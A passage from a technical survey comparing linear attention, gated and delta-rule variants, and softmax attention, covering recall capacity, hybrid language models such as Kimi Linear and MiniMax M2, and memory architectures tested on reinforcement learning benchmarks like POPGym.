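At realistic sizes, the bound allows very long strings. The eight-layer linear-attention network of width 256 from the previous section has a state of about 2.2 million bits, enough in principle for some 460,000 random letters. Trained models fail on much shorter strings. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 50 letters. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. In another test, language models had to look up a number in a phone book in their input. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million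 weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The number of bits cannot explain these failures, which depend on what training teaches the model to store.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, extended the limits to tasks with a one-word answer. One is associative recall, in which the model reads $n$ symbols, then receives one of them and must name the symbol that followed it. Another is to name the symbol at a given position. Suppose one person runs the model on the sequence and gives only the final state to a second person, who then chooses the position. If the model always answers correctly, the second person can recover the whole sequence by trying every position, so the state must contain all the information in the sequence. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than $n$, including one that uses linear attention, therefore fails on long enough sequences,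 even if it writes out any amount of intermediate reasoning first.

The proof assumes that the model must answer correctly on every sequence and that the query arrives after the data. Wen and colleagues contrast the failure with constant-size transformers that solve these tasks, but "constant size" refers to the weights. The transformer's cache grows with $n$, as the memory of any model that solves these tasks must under the proof's assumptions.

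The difficulty largely disappears when the query comes first. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by putting a short key before the text instead of after it. Fixed-state models that had done poorly on long texts with the key last had perfect accuracy with the key first on texts longer than those in training, because they only had to store the key and detect a match. A T-maze is similarly easy because the agent only has to store one bit.

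Full attention has weaknesses too. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, studied environments in which the agent must report a property of the whole history, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even. A recurrent network can store that answer in one bit and flip it at each 1. Softmax attention averages over the history, so changing one of $n$ inputs changes its output by an amount on the order of $1/n$. As the history grows, a policy that responds smoothly to that output will eventually miss the change. Linear attention with ELU+1 also averages, so it has the same problem. Most tests of pure recall avoid it because the answer depends on only a few past steps.

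### Why softmax attention resists a shortcut

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can compute exact softmax attention over long sequences much faster than by comparing every query with every key. The hypothesis, which is unproved, states roughly that no algorithm can test whether a logical formula has a solution much faster than by trying every assignment. If it holds, an agent that computes exact softmax attention over its whole history cannot reduce its computation at step $t$ to, say, $t^{0.9}$. Otherwise, answering $T$ queries against $T$ stored keys would take only about $T^{1.9}$ operations, which the theorem excludes.

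The theorem concerns computing time, while the copying and recall bounds concern memory. It also does not rule out savings of less than a power of $T$, and it implies little about short histories.

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows when attention becomes hard to approximate. For vectors with about $\log n$ entries, an algorithm can approximate attention over $n$ steps in nearly linear time if the scores grow more slowly than $\log n$. Once the scores reach the order of $\log n$, a close approximation takes essentially quadratic time, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Softmax attention also needs a score lead of about $\ln n$ to pick one step out of $n$, so approximation starts to take quadratic time at about the score size that recall requires.

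### When a sum is enough

An agent that adapts to a new task may not need to recall individual steps, because it can use the posterior, the probability of each task given the history, instead. Beck and colleagues use the Markov property to show that the posterior does not depend on the order of events.

By Bayes's rule, the posterior of a task $\mathcal{M}$ is proportional to its prior probability $P(\mathcal{M})$ times the probability of the history in that task. The Markov property splits the second factor into one term per transition:

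$$P(\mathcal{M} \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\mathcal{M}) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} P(s_{i+1}, r_i \mid s_i, a_i, \mathcal{M}).$$

Beck and colleagues include the action in each term. The agent chooses its actions without direct access to $\mathcal{M}$, so the probability of each choice is the same for every task and cancels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\mathcal{M} \mid h_t) = \log P(\mathcal{M}) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \log P(s_{i+1}, r_i \mid s_i, a_i, \mathcal{M}) + \text{constant}.$$

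Shuffling the transitions leaves the sum unchanged, and the agent can update it by adding one term per step, as linear attention does.

The argument holds only if the agent observes the full state within each task, the task stays the same throughout the meta-episode, and each input contains a whole transition, including the previous state. Agents' inputs often omit the previous state. The sum has one entry for every possible task, so a small state is enough only if there are few tasks or if a few numbers summarize the evidence.

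**A coin's bias.** In T-Maze Latent, one of Beck and colleagues' environments, the agent receives a 0 or a 1 at every step. The probability of a 1 is 50 or 70 percent, depending on the task. Each 1 adds $\ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336$ to the log-odds of the 70 percent task, and each 0 adds $\ln(0.3/0.5) = -0.511$. The agent needs to keep only this running total, however long the episode. After 100 steps with 70 ones, the log-odds are 8.2, or about 3,700 to 1.

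Linear attention loses some information when it divides its sum by a denominator. Seven ones in ten steps give the same average as 70 in 100, although the odds after ten steps are only 2.3 to 1. The agent therefore also needs the number of steps, which its designer can add to the input. In the experiment, a memory that took the average of its inputs did better than one that took the maximum, as this calculation would suggest. Adding a recurrent network to the memory removed the difference.

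When the task is to repeat the observation from $k$ steps ago, the answer depends on the order of events. With $k = 2$, the histories 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 require different answers but have the same sum. The posterior argument does not apply, because the agent's current observation leaves out part of the state, the last $k$ observations.

An agent can restore the order by putting the step number into the keys, but it then runs into the capacity limit. If it rotates through 64 orthogonal keys, each key has received ten values after 640 steps, and the value the agent needs gets only a tenth of the weight. Linear attention fails even for small $k$ because it cannot drop values that are no longer needed. A recurrent network can replace old observations with new ones, so with eight kinds of observation and $k = 10$, it needs only 30 bits.

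In the Planning Game, which Beck and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. Each task arranges the nine states differently, and the agent has to reach a series of goals. It observes its state and the goal, so the posterior argument applies and the order in which it explored doesn't matter. It still has to remember the layout, for instance by storing each state-move pair as a key and the resulting state as the value. With four moves there are 36 pairs, which fit into a head with 64 orthogonal keys. A 4 × 4 grid has 64 pairs and just fits, while a 5 × 5 grid has 100 and does not.

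When an agent revisits a cell in the maze, it stores the same key-value pair again, and the average of identical values is that value, so the length of the episode makes no difference. The state has to grow with the size of the maze, whereas a key-value cache grows with every step the agent takes.

Beck and colleagues' results on the Planning Game fit this analysis, although their memory kept the maximum of its inputs instead of their sum. A version that ignored the order of its inputs eventually reached about the same return as one that also contained a recurrent network, but it learned more slowly at first. They attribute the delay to an easier strategy, searching the whole grid again for each goal, which requires the agent to remember where it is in its search. When they hid the state and let the agent observe only whether it was at the goal, the recurrent network learned this search,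 but the version that ignored order did not.

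## Forgetting and overwriting: improved forms of linear attention

Plain linear attention can only add to its state, and researchers have addressed this in two ways. One lets old contents fade at a rate the network controls. The other reads the state before each write and stores only a correction.

Pramanik and colleagues built on fading with the Gated Linear Transformer (GaLiTe), which adds learned gates to linear attention. AGaLiTe approximates GaLiTe with less computation.

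### A decay rate for every entry

At each step GaLiTe computes two vectors of gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input. The vector $b_t$ has one gate for each row of the state matrix and $g_t$ has one for each column. The update is

$$C_t = \left[(1-b_t)(1-g_t)^\top\right] \odot C_{t-1} + (b_t \odot v_t)(g_t \odot k_t)^\top, \qquad s_t = (1-g_t) \odot s_{t-1} + g_t \odot k_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The output is still $C_t q_t / (s_t^\top q_t)$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ keeps a fraction $(1-b_{t,i})(1-g_{t,j})$ of its old content. Gates near 1 replace the content, and gates near 0 preserve it and ignore the new input.

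Keeping information for a long time requires gates that are almost completely shut. Suppose the T-maze signal sits in one entry while the agent walks a 200-step corridor. If both gates for that entry stay at 0.01, less than 2 percent of the signal is left at the junction, compared with 67 percent if they stay at 0.001.

GaLiTe also learns its feature map, where Katharopoulos and colleagues had fixed theirs in advance. It computes two short vectors from the input, sets their negative entries to zero, and writes out their outer product as one long vector:

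$$k_t = \operatorname{flat}\!\left(\operatorname{relu}(W_1 x_t)\,\operatorname{relu}(W_K x_t)^\top\right), \qquad q_t = \operatorname{flat}\!\left(\operatorname{relu}(W_2 x_t)\,\operatorname{relu}(W_Q x_t)^\top\right).$$

The first short vector has $\eta$ entries and the second has $d_h$, so $d_k = \eta d_h$. With $\eta = 4$ and $d_h = 64$, the network gets 256 features from 68 numbers. It builds the column gates $g_t$ in the same way.

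The similarity of two such keys is the similarity of their first short vectors times the similarity of their second. If the first short vector is (1,0,0,0) for the signal and (0,1,0,0) for every corridor step, the signal's key is orthogonal to all the corridor keys, whatever the second vector contains, while ELU+1 keys can only approach orthogonality.

A larger feature map needs a larger state. A GaLiTe head of this size stores 16,640 numbers, four times as many as a head with ELU+1, and a network with GTrXL's 96 heads would store 1.6 million.

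### Replacing the matrix with a few vectors

After all the fading, GaLiTe's state is a sum of outer products $a_i c_i^\top$, one for each step, where $a_i$ is what remains of the value from step $i$ and $c_i$ what remains of the key. It would be much cheaper to store only the sum of the $a_i$ and the sum of the $c_i$. With two steps, however, multiplying those sums gives

$$(a_1 + a_2)(c_1 + c_2)^\top = a_1c_1^\top + a_2c_2^\top + a_1c_2^\top + a_2c_1^\top,$$

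and the last two terms pair each value with the wrong key. A second pair of sums, with the sign of step 2 reversed, gives the same expression with those two terms negative. Adding the two products cancels the wrong pairings and leaves twice the right answer.

AGaLiTe extends this trick to longer histories by using cosines in place of the signs. For $j = 0, \ldots, r$ and $\omega_j = 2\pi j / r$, it maintains

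$$\tilde v_t^{(j)} = (1-b_t) \odot \tilde v_{t-1}^{(j)} + \cos(\omega_j t)\, b_t \odot v_t, \qquad \tilde k_t^{(j)} = (1-g_t) \odot \tilde k_{t-1}^{(j)} + \cos(\omega_j t)\, g_t \odot k_t,$$

and the output is

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{r} \tilde v_t^{(j)} \left(\tilde k_t^{(j)} \cdot q_t\right)}{2r \; s_t^\top q_t}.$$

The approximation becomes exact as $r$ goes to infinity. For a fixed $r$, the cosines repeat every $r$ steps, so the wrong pairings between steps $r$ apart never cancel. With $r = 7$, the largest value in the experiments, the cosines divide all the steps of an episode into only four groups and do not separate steps within a group. Pramanik and colleagues found the error small for most settings, but they measured it on 100 random steps, where fading had already removed much of the older material.

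The table gives the cost of one decision, where $d$ is the width of the network and $M$ the length of GTrXL's window.

| Method | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| GTrXL | $O(Md)$ | $O(Md^2)$ |
| Linear attention | $O(d_k d)$ | $O(d_k d)$ |
| GaLiTe | $O(\eta d^2)$ | $O(\eta d^2)$ |
| AGaLiTe | $O(r \eta d)$ | $O(d^2 + r \eta d)$ |

GTrXL needs $O(Md^2)$ operations when it projects all $M$ stored vectors into keys and values again at every decision. AGaLiTe reportedly uses 125 times fewer operations per head in T-Maze than GTrXL with a window of 256, but that figure depends on this repeated projection. A GTrXL head that cached its keys and values would need about 57,000 multiplications, compared with about 46,000 for AGaLiTe.

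AGaLiTe's reported memory saving of 36.6 times per head also falls to about nine times when counted by layer. The per-head figure compares the 896 numbers in one AGaLiTe head with the 32,768 that GTrXL stores for a whole layer and shares among four heads.

In T-Maze, Mystery Path and Craftax, Pramanik and colleagues set $r = 1$. Every cosine is then 1, which makes $\tilde k_t$ identical to $s_t$, and the fraction cancels to leave

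$$y_t = \tilde v_t = (1-b_t) \odot \tilde v_{t-1} + b_t \odot v_t.$$

The keys and queries have disappeared, leaving a running average of the values with a learned gate, which is closer to a simple recurrent network than to attention. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it changes what they are evidence for. It also conflicts with one of the paper's ablations, in which the learned feature map beat ELU+1 in a 200-step T-Maze over 50 runs, because the equations imply that the feature map should make no difference at $r = 1$. Either the code differs from the equations or the gap has another cause.

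### AGaLiTe against GTrXL

Pramanik and colleagues replaced the attention in GTrXL with their own and kept its layer order and gates, so differences in performance should come from the memory. The two networks were similar in size, and both had tuned learning rates. In the table, GTrXL-128 means GTrXL with a window of 128 steps.

| Task | Episode length | Longest GTrXL window | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
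| T-Maze | corridors of 120 to 200 | 256 | 50 | AGaLiTe and GaLiTe match GTrXL-256 |
| Mystery Path, grid version | up to 128 | 128 | 15 | AGaLiTe matches GTrXL-128 with $\eta = 4$ and has a higher mean with $\eta = 8$ |
| Mystery Path, full version | up to 512 | 128 | 5 | as in the grid version |
| Craftax | varies | 128 | 15 | AGaLiTe earns more reward |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | 4,000 | 256 | 3 | similar final reward, GTrXL faster early on |

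In this T-Maze the agent also receives its position and six random bits at each step. After 5 million steps of training, GTrXL-256 did well at every length, while GTrXL-128 failed in corridors longer than 120. With four layers, GTrXL-128 could in principle have relayed the signal across 512 steps, so its failure fits the earlier argument that training does little to encourage such a relay. Plain linear attention and a GRU both beat the LSTM, but their success rates fell in the longest corridors.

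In Mystery Path, an agent must cross a 7 × 7 grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which squares were safe. Pramanik and colleagues report a gain of more than 37 percent over GTrXL on "a pixel-based navigation task", which they don't name where they report this gain. It must be Mystery Path, since the only other such task, Memory Maze, ended in a near tie.

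In the full version of Mystery Path, GTrXL's longest window covers a quarter of the length of the longest episodes. Pramanik and colleagues did not test a window of 512, and in T-Maze, doubling the window was enough to close the gap. The 37 percent is therefore a fair measure of AGaLiTe's gain over a short window, but it does not show that a gated state remembers better than full attention over the whole episode. The same limit applies to the results on Craftax, a survival game on a large map, where the agents trained for a billion steps and GTrXL had only the 128-step window.

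The measured savings come from Memory Maze, a 3D maze in which the agent has to keep returning to coloured objects. With 22 million weights each, AGaLiTe processed 536 frames per second and GTrXL 374. Pramanik and colleagues describe this 43 percent increase as at least 40 percent less computation for inference, but the time per frame fell by only 30 percent. Memory use fell by 52 percent.

The near tie in reward is weaker evidence about memory. In a 13 × 13 maze, GTrXL did about equally well with windows of 64, 128 and 256, and Pramanik and colleagues suspect that none of the agents used long-term memory much.

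Of AGaLiTe's components, the evidence is clearest for the gates. Removing the gates made AGaLiTe perform much worse in the grid version of Mystery Path, where an agent has to select what to remember.

### Writing only the difference

GaLiTe fades an entry without first checking what the state would return. The delta rule does check. Schlag and colleagues proposed it for linear attention in the same paper that set out the capacity limit, and the resulting model is called DeltaNet. At each step the network reads the state with the new key, subtracts the result from the new value and stores only the difference:

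$$C_t = C_{t-1} + w_t\,(v_t - C_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The write strength $w_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the keys have length 1.

In the first worked example, the state (3,9) holds 3 under the key (1,0) and 9 under (0,1). When the value 7 arrives under (1,0), the state returns 3 for that key, so the difference is 4, and with $w_t = 1$ the new state is (7,9). A query of (1,0) then returns 7, whereas plain linear attention returned the average, 5. With $w_t = 0.5$, the state would move only halfway, and the query would also return 5.

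Overwriting does not increase the state's capacity. Suppose the 7 arrives under the key (0.6, 0.8) instead. The state returns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 9 for that key, so the difference is −2 and the new state is (1.8, 7.4). The new key returns exactly 7, but the older two keys now return 1.8 and 7.4 instead of 3 and 9. When keys overlap, the delta rule keeps the newest item accurate at the expense of the others.

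DeltaNet keeps an item forever if no later key overlaps with the item's key. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole state by a number $f_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write. Starting from (3,9) with $f_t = 0.5$, the state first shrinks to (1.5,4.5). Writing 7 under (1,0) then changes it to (7,4.5). The new value is stored exactly, and the 9, which was not overwritten, has been halved. Some papers use the names differently. Pandey and Singh, for example, use "DeltaNet" for a version that already has such a gate.

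One number for the whole state is crude, because the network cannot hold the T-maze signal and clear out everything else at the same time. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each column its own rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to

$$C_t = C_{t-1}F_t + w_t\,(v_t - C_{t-1}F_t k_t)\,k_t^\top,$$

where $F_t$ is a diagonal matrix with one rate per column. If all the rates are equal, this is Gated DeltaNet. GaLiTe's gates are finer still, since they also vary by row, but GaLiTe has no correction step.

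The correction matters for recall. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests two-layer models trained to reverse random strings, look up stored pairs and track 64 separate stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate at lengths from 256 to 2,048. Mamba-2, which decays its state but does not correct it, failed at all three tasks.

### Linear and full attention in one model

Kimi Linear is a language model with 48 billion weights that uses 3 billion of them for each token. Its layers repeat in a pattern of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer. It keeps some full attention because Zhang and colleagues consider long-context retrieval the main bottleneck of purely linear models, as the capacity results would suggest.

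They chose the proportion by training smaller models with 16 layers on the same computing budget. Lower perplexity is better.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| none (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The differences are small, and a hybrid with 15 KDA layers for every full-attention layer is worse than full attention alone. The comparison doesn't include a model without full attention.

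Zhang and colleagues then trained three versions of the large model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The long-context tests use inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid with KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER, long-context retrieval and reasoning | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2, long-document questions | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
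| Average of all long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

They conclude that the hybrid can replace full attention outright. The KDA hybrid led on most tests, but the Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind full attention on long inputs, so the result depends on the kind of linear layer. The team that designed KDA also ran these tests. Some outside support comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report from the Russian company Yandex, where KDA beat the Gated DeltaNet of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next in tests on models of 5 to 15 billion weights. Yandex then adopted KDA with the same three-to-one pattern.

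At a context of one million tokens, the hybrid took 1.84 milliseconds per output token and the full-attention model took 11.48, according to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026). Part of the speedup comes from the hybrid's smaller cache, which lets a processor serve more requests at once.

For an agent, each step of a hybrid still takes O($t$) compute. With full attention in one of every four layers, the cache is about 75 percent smaller but keeps growing with the agent's history.

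Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, still needs a large cache for its full-attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. Among the 2026 hybrids that paper surveyed, the most common share of full attention is about a quarter. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), K3's 24 full-attention layers store 27,648 bytes per token in a standard 16-bit format, or 27.6 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used full attention, the cache would take 107 gigabytes.

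A fixed-size state also makes it harder to reuse earlier computation between an agent's turns. A server can cut a key-value cache back to the point where two inputs diverge, but a linear state has already merged the later tokens with the earlier ones, so the server needs a copy saved at or before that point. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, acknowledges that KDA poses new challenges for this kind of caching. Moonshot wrote an implementation for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and reports that more than 90 percent of input in coding work comes from the cache.

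Alibaba has stayed with hybrids as well. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from a mix of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01 to only full attention in M2, released in October 2025. MiniMax (2025) explained the change in a post whose main conclusion was that "efficient attention still has some way to go".

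The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in small-scale experiments. At larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several separate pieces of information. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not be confident that the test would predict performance at a still larger scale, or that the hybrid had no other weaknesses. Finding out would have used much of the computing that linear attention was supposed to save.

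The other reasons were practical. Linear attention was far more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and MiniMax's earlier model M1 had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Prefix caching and other standard ways of speeding up generation needed new solutions to work with linear attention. Existing linear designs also wasted processing power because they spent much of their time waiting for memory. MiniMax estimated that linear attention should in theory become more efficient than full attention beyond only a few thousand tokens, but said that these problems stood in the way.

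MiniMax's post describes the deployment problems as solvable, but many readers took it as a rejection of efficient attention in general. tscholak (2025), who was building hybrid models at the time, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this.

Kimi K3 has since shown that a hybrid can work at more than ten times the size of M2, which has 230 billion weights. This partly addresses MiniMax's worry about scale. The K3 announcement compares the model with other companies' models but not with a full-attention version of itself, so it doesn't show how much the linear layers reduce quality.

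MiniMax kept full attention in M2.5 and M2.7, then previewed M3 with sparse attention in May 2026, as reported in VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses sparse attention, with a small index that selects which blocks of the history the main attention reads.

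## Linear attention and recurrent memory compared on reinforcement learning benchmarks

Kimi Linear and similar models were trained on more than a trillion tokens of existing text. A reinforcement learning agent usually has far less experience to learn from, and that experience changes whenever the agent's policy does, so a memory that works well in a language model may do badly in an agent. Since 2023, several studies have tested this by changing only the memory and keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Their rankings of the memories have depended heavily on the experimental set-up.

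### POPGym

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) introduced 15 small partially observable environments and tested each at three levels of difficulty. Some are pure memory tests. In Repeat First, the agent has to keep naming the first card it received, and in Repeat Previous, it has to name the card from a fixed number of steps ago. Others are games with a hidden board, balancing tasks with some measurements missing, and mazes. The total reward in an episode always lies between −1 and 1.

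The researchers trained 13 kinds of memory with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran each setting three times, for 15 million steps per run and more than 1,700 runs in all. A run's score is the average episode reward in its best training epoch. Two of the memories were linear attention: the version by Katharopoulos and colleagues, and the fast weight programmer by Schlag and colleagues, here without the denominator. The table gives averages for some of the models.

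| Memory | All environments | Without the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network, the simplest recurrent network | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Last four observations | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Linear attention | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Fast weight programmer | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| No memory | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| S4D, a state-space model | −0.180 | −0.119 |

Six of the 13 models, including linear attention and S4D, had beaten the LSTM and GRU by wide margins in supervised learning, where a network trains on fixed examples with known answers. None beat the GRU in the reinforcement learning benchmark. Morad and colleagues concluded that supervised learning is "a bad proxy for RL" but did not determine why.

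Results on single tasks suggest some causes.

| Task | Linear attention | Fast weight programmer | GRU | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First, hard | 0.867 | 0.915 | 0.940 | −0.355 |
| Repeat Previous, easy | 0.060 | 0.200 | 1.000 | −0.320 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | −0.485 | −0.443 | −0.428 | −0.486 |
| Maze escape, easy | −0.043 | −0.078 | 0.959 | 0.961 |

Linear attention held one item well for a whole episode, as in Pramanik and colleagues' T-maze, where it beat the LSTM. It did badly at Repeat Previous even on the easy setting, as one would expect, because its memory is a sum that cannot drop old cards. In the maze-escape task, a network without memory can succeed by following the walls, so linear attention's low score means that adding it made an easy task harder to learn, and has nothing to do with recall.

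The size of the state also put linear attention at a disadvantage. Morad and colleagues limited every model's state to 256 numbers, because a 256 × 256 state could hold every observation of an episode, which lasts at most 1,024 steps, while the recurrent networks would have to compress. For linear attention, the limit means a 16 × 16 matrix with room for 16 orthogonal keys. The eight-layer network from the earlier cost comparison stores 264 times as much. The limit also left the linear attention models with fewer weights than the recurrent networks. This is a fair test of compression, but it doesn't show much about how linear attention performs at the sizes at which it had done well elsewhere.

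They also used the same settings for every model, chosen by trial and error on Repeat First and Repeat Previous. S4D often crashed because its weights exploded, so its last place may be due more to those settings than to its memory.

POPGym did not include a softmax transformer. Morad and colleagues ruled out transformers for long episodes because their memory use grows quadratically with episode length. But at 1,024 steps, an attention matrix takes only about 4 megabytes per head, and each weight update used the equivalent of only eight full episodes. Softmax attention would probably have been feasible, and without it as a baseline, the benchmark cannot show what linear attention gives up.

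### What forgetting contributes

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, designed a memory that fades by construction. Its state is a matrix of complex numbers, and at every step the network multiplies each entry by a fixed factor and adds the new input:

$$S_t = \gamma \odot S_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t \mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \gamma_{jk} = e^{-\alpha_j} e^{-i\omega_k}.$$

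The rate $\alpha_j$ controls how fast an entry fades, and $\omega_k$ rotates it, which records how long ago an input arrived. Both are learned in training and stay fixed during an episode, unlike GaLiTe's gates, which respond to each input. A separate gate controls how much of the current input enters as $\tilde{x}_t$.

On POPGym, with the original settings unchanged, this memory averaged 0.399, ahead of the GRU's 0.349. Morad and colleagues then removed the memory's parts one at a time.

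| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.399 |
| No input gate | 0.392 |
| Decay rates fixed in advance | 0.390 |
| No rotation | 0.382 |
| No decay | 0.333 |

Removing decay hurt performance the most, leaving the model below the GRU. Fixing the decay rates in advance barely hurt performance, so on these tasks having the state fade matters much more than learning how fast it fades. In a Repeat Previous task with a delay of 32 steps, the part of the network that chooses actions learned to let inputs fade to a tenth of their strength after about 32 steps, which is roughly how long it needed to remember each card.

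But the version without decay still scored 0.333, far above linear attention's 0.138, even though its state also only accumulates. So the lack of decay cannot explain all of linear attention's deficit. The two models also differ in their gates, state size and treatment of time, and the ablation does not separate the effects of these differences.

The complete model also outperformed recurrent networks on average under two other learning algorithms on a set of control tasks, even though only the recurrent networks had been tuned for each task. It trained nearly a hundred times faster than a GRU on a GPU. Morad led both this study and POPGym, so a replication by another group would add more evidence than another result from the same group.

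### Resetting a memory in parallel

Lu and colleagues returned to the family that had come last. Their S5 is a state-space model with a fixed update, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. A training program can compute all the states of a stored sequence in parallel because each step is a function, $h \mapsto Ah + b$ with $b = Bx_t$, and two such functions combine into one of the same form:

$$(A_1, b_1) \text{ then } (A_2, b_2) \;=\; (A_2A_1,\; A_2b_1 + b_2).$$

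How the steps are grouped does not affect the result, so processors can combine neighbouring steps, then the resulting pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,024 steps.

Agents' data complicate this because a fixed-length stretch of experience may contain the end of one episode and the start of the next, and the state has to return to zero between them. A recurrent network can reset its state as it steps through the data, and a transformer can mask out the previous episode, but the parallel calculation had no way to reset the state. Lu and colleagues gave each step a flag that shows whether it starts an episode. When the program combines two blocks and the later one contains a start, it discards the earlier block.

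For example, with $A = 0.5$, consider four steps where $b$ is 4, 2, 6 and 8 and a new episode begins at the third. The first two steps combine to (0.25, 4), and the last two combine to (0.25, 11) with the flag set. Joining the two blocks gives 11, the state the second episode would reach on its own. Without the flag, the result would be 0.25 × 4 + 11 = 12, which includes 1 carried over from the first episode. The same method works for linear attention, since its running sum is the case $A = 1$.

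S5's speed gain applies to training, not to acting, and depends on the length of the training sequences. In the POPGym tests, training made 240 passes over parts of each batch, and a GRU had to process up to 1,024 steps in order in every pass. S5 ran "over six times faster" than the GRU according to the paper's results section, though the figure is over five times in the abstract and nearly five in the conclusion. In a simple T-maze test with sequences of 32 steps, S5 was nearly twice as fast as an LSTM.

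That T-maze test was also the only one in which Lu and colleagues ran a transformer. They plotted memory use, running time and reward against the length of the maze, with five runs per point. The transformer's median run had a perfect score, as did S5's, but the LSTM's did not. Lu and colleagues left transformers out of every later experiment because the transformer's running time grew faster than S5's, so its absence from the later tables is not evidence that it remembers less well.

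On POPGym they ran five hard tasks, with eight runs each.

| Hard task | S5 | GRU, rerun | GRU, original | Linear attention, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, part of the state hidden | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| The same with noise | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.390 | 0.366 |
| Pendulum, part of the state hidden | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.828 | 0.698 |
| The same with noise | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.657 | 0.553 |
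| Repeat Previous | 0.91 | −0.46 | −0.428 | −0.485 |

The Repeat Previous score is striking because the best model in the original study scored only 0.191. But S5 leads only because of that task. On the other four, S5 and the rerun GRU both average about 0.66.

The scores in the table also depend heavily on the set-up. The GRU's score on the noisy cart-pole fell from 0.390 to 0.27 when Lu and colleagues replaced the original version of PPO with a more standard one. This drop was five times the original gap between the GRU and linear attention. S4D, a close relative of S5, had scored −0.491 on Repeat Previous. S5 had four layers of 256 state entries because Lu and colleagues matched its number of weights, not its state size, to the GRU's. They did not rerun linear attention under the same rule, so we can't tell from these numbers whether it would have improved as much.

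S5 also did well on longer histories. In one meta-RL test, every task was cart-pole with its observations and actions scrambled by a random matrix, and the agent had 16 attempts to work out the scrambling. S5 outperformed the GRU and ran twice as fast. Unlike the GRU, it still performed well when the test was extended to 32 attempts. In a larger test that scrambled six different control tasks in the same way, S5 outperformed an LSTM. It also transferred to some tasks outside its training set, but failed on one with unfamiliar observations, actions and rewards.

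### Separating memory from learning

A low score can mean that an agent forgot something or that its memory made the policy harder to train. To separate these explanations, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten arcade-style games in two versions, one showing the whole state on the screen and one hiding part of it. The observability gap is the reward an agent loses when part of the state is hidden. The memory bias is how much more reward an agent with memory earns than one without when the whole state is visible. Memory can't help in a fully visible game, so a negative bias means that it made training harder.

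The comparison covers seven memories, with five runs each. It uses a recent algorithm that learns the value of each action without storing old data. The table gives average rewards on three games. The LRU (linear recurrent unit) is a simple relative of S5.

| Memory | Mine Sweeper, visible | Mine Sweeper, hidden | Hard Navigator, visible | Hard Navigator, hidden | Skittles, visible | Skittles, hidden |
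|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| GRU | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| LRU | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Linear attention | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.40 | −0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Softmax transformer | 0.61 | 0.43 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

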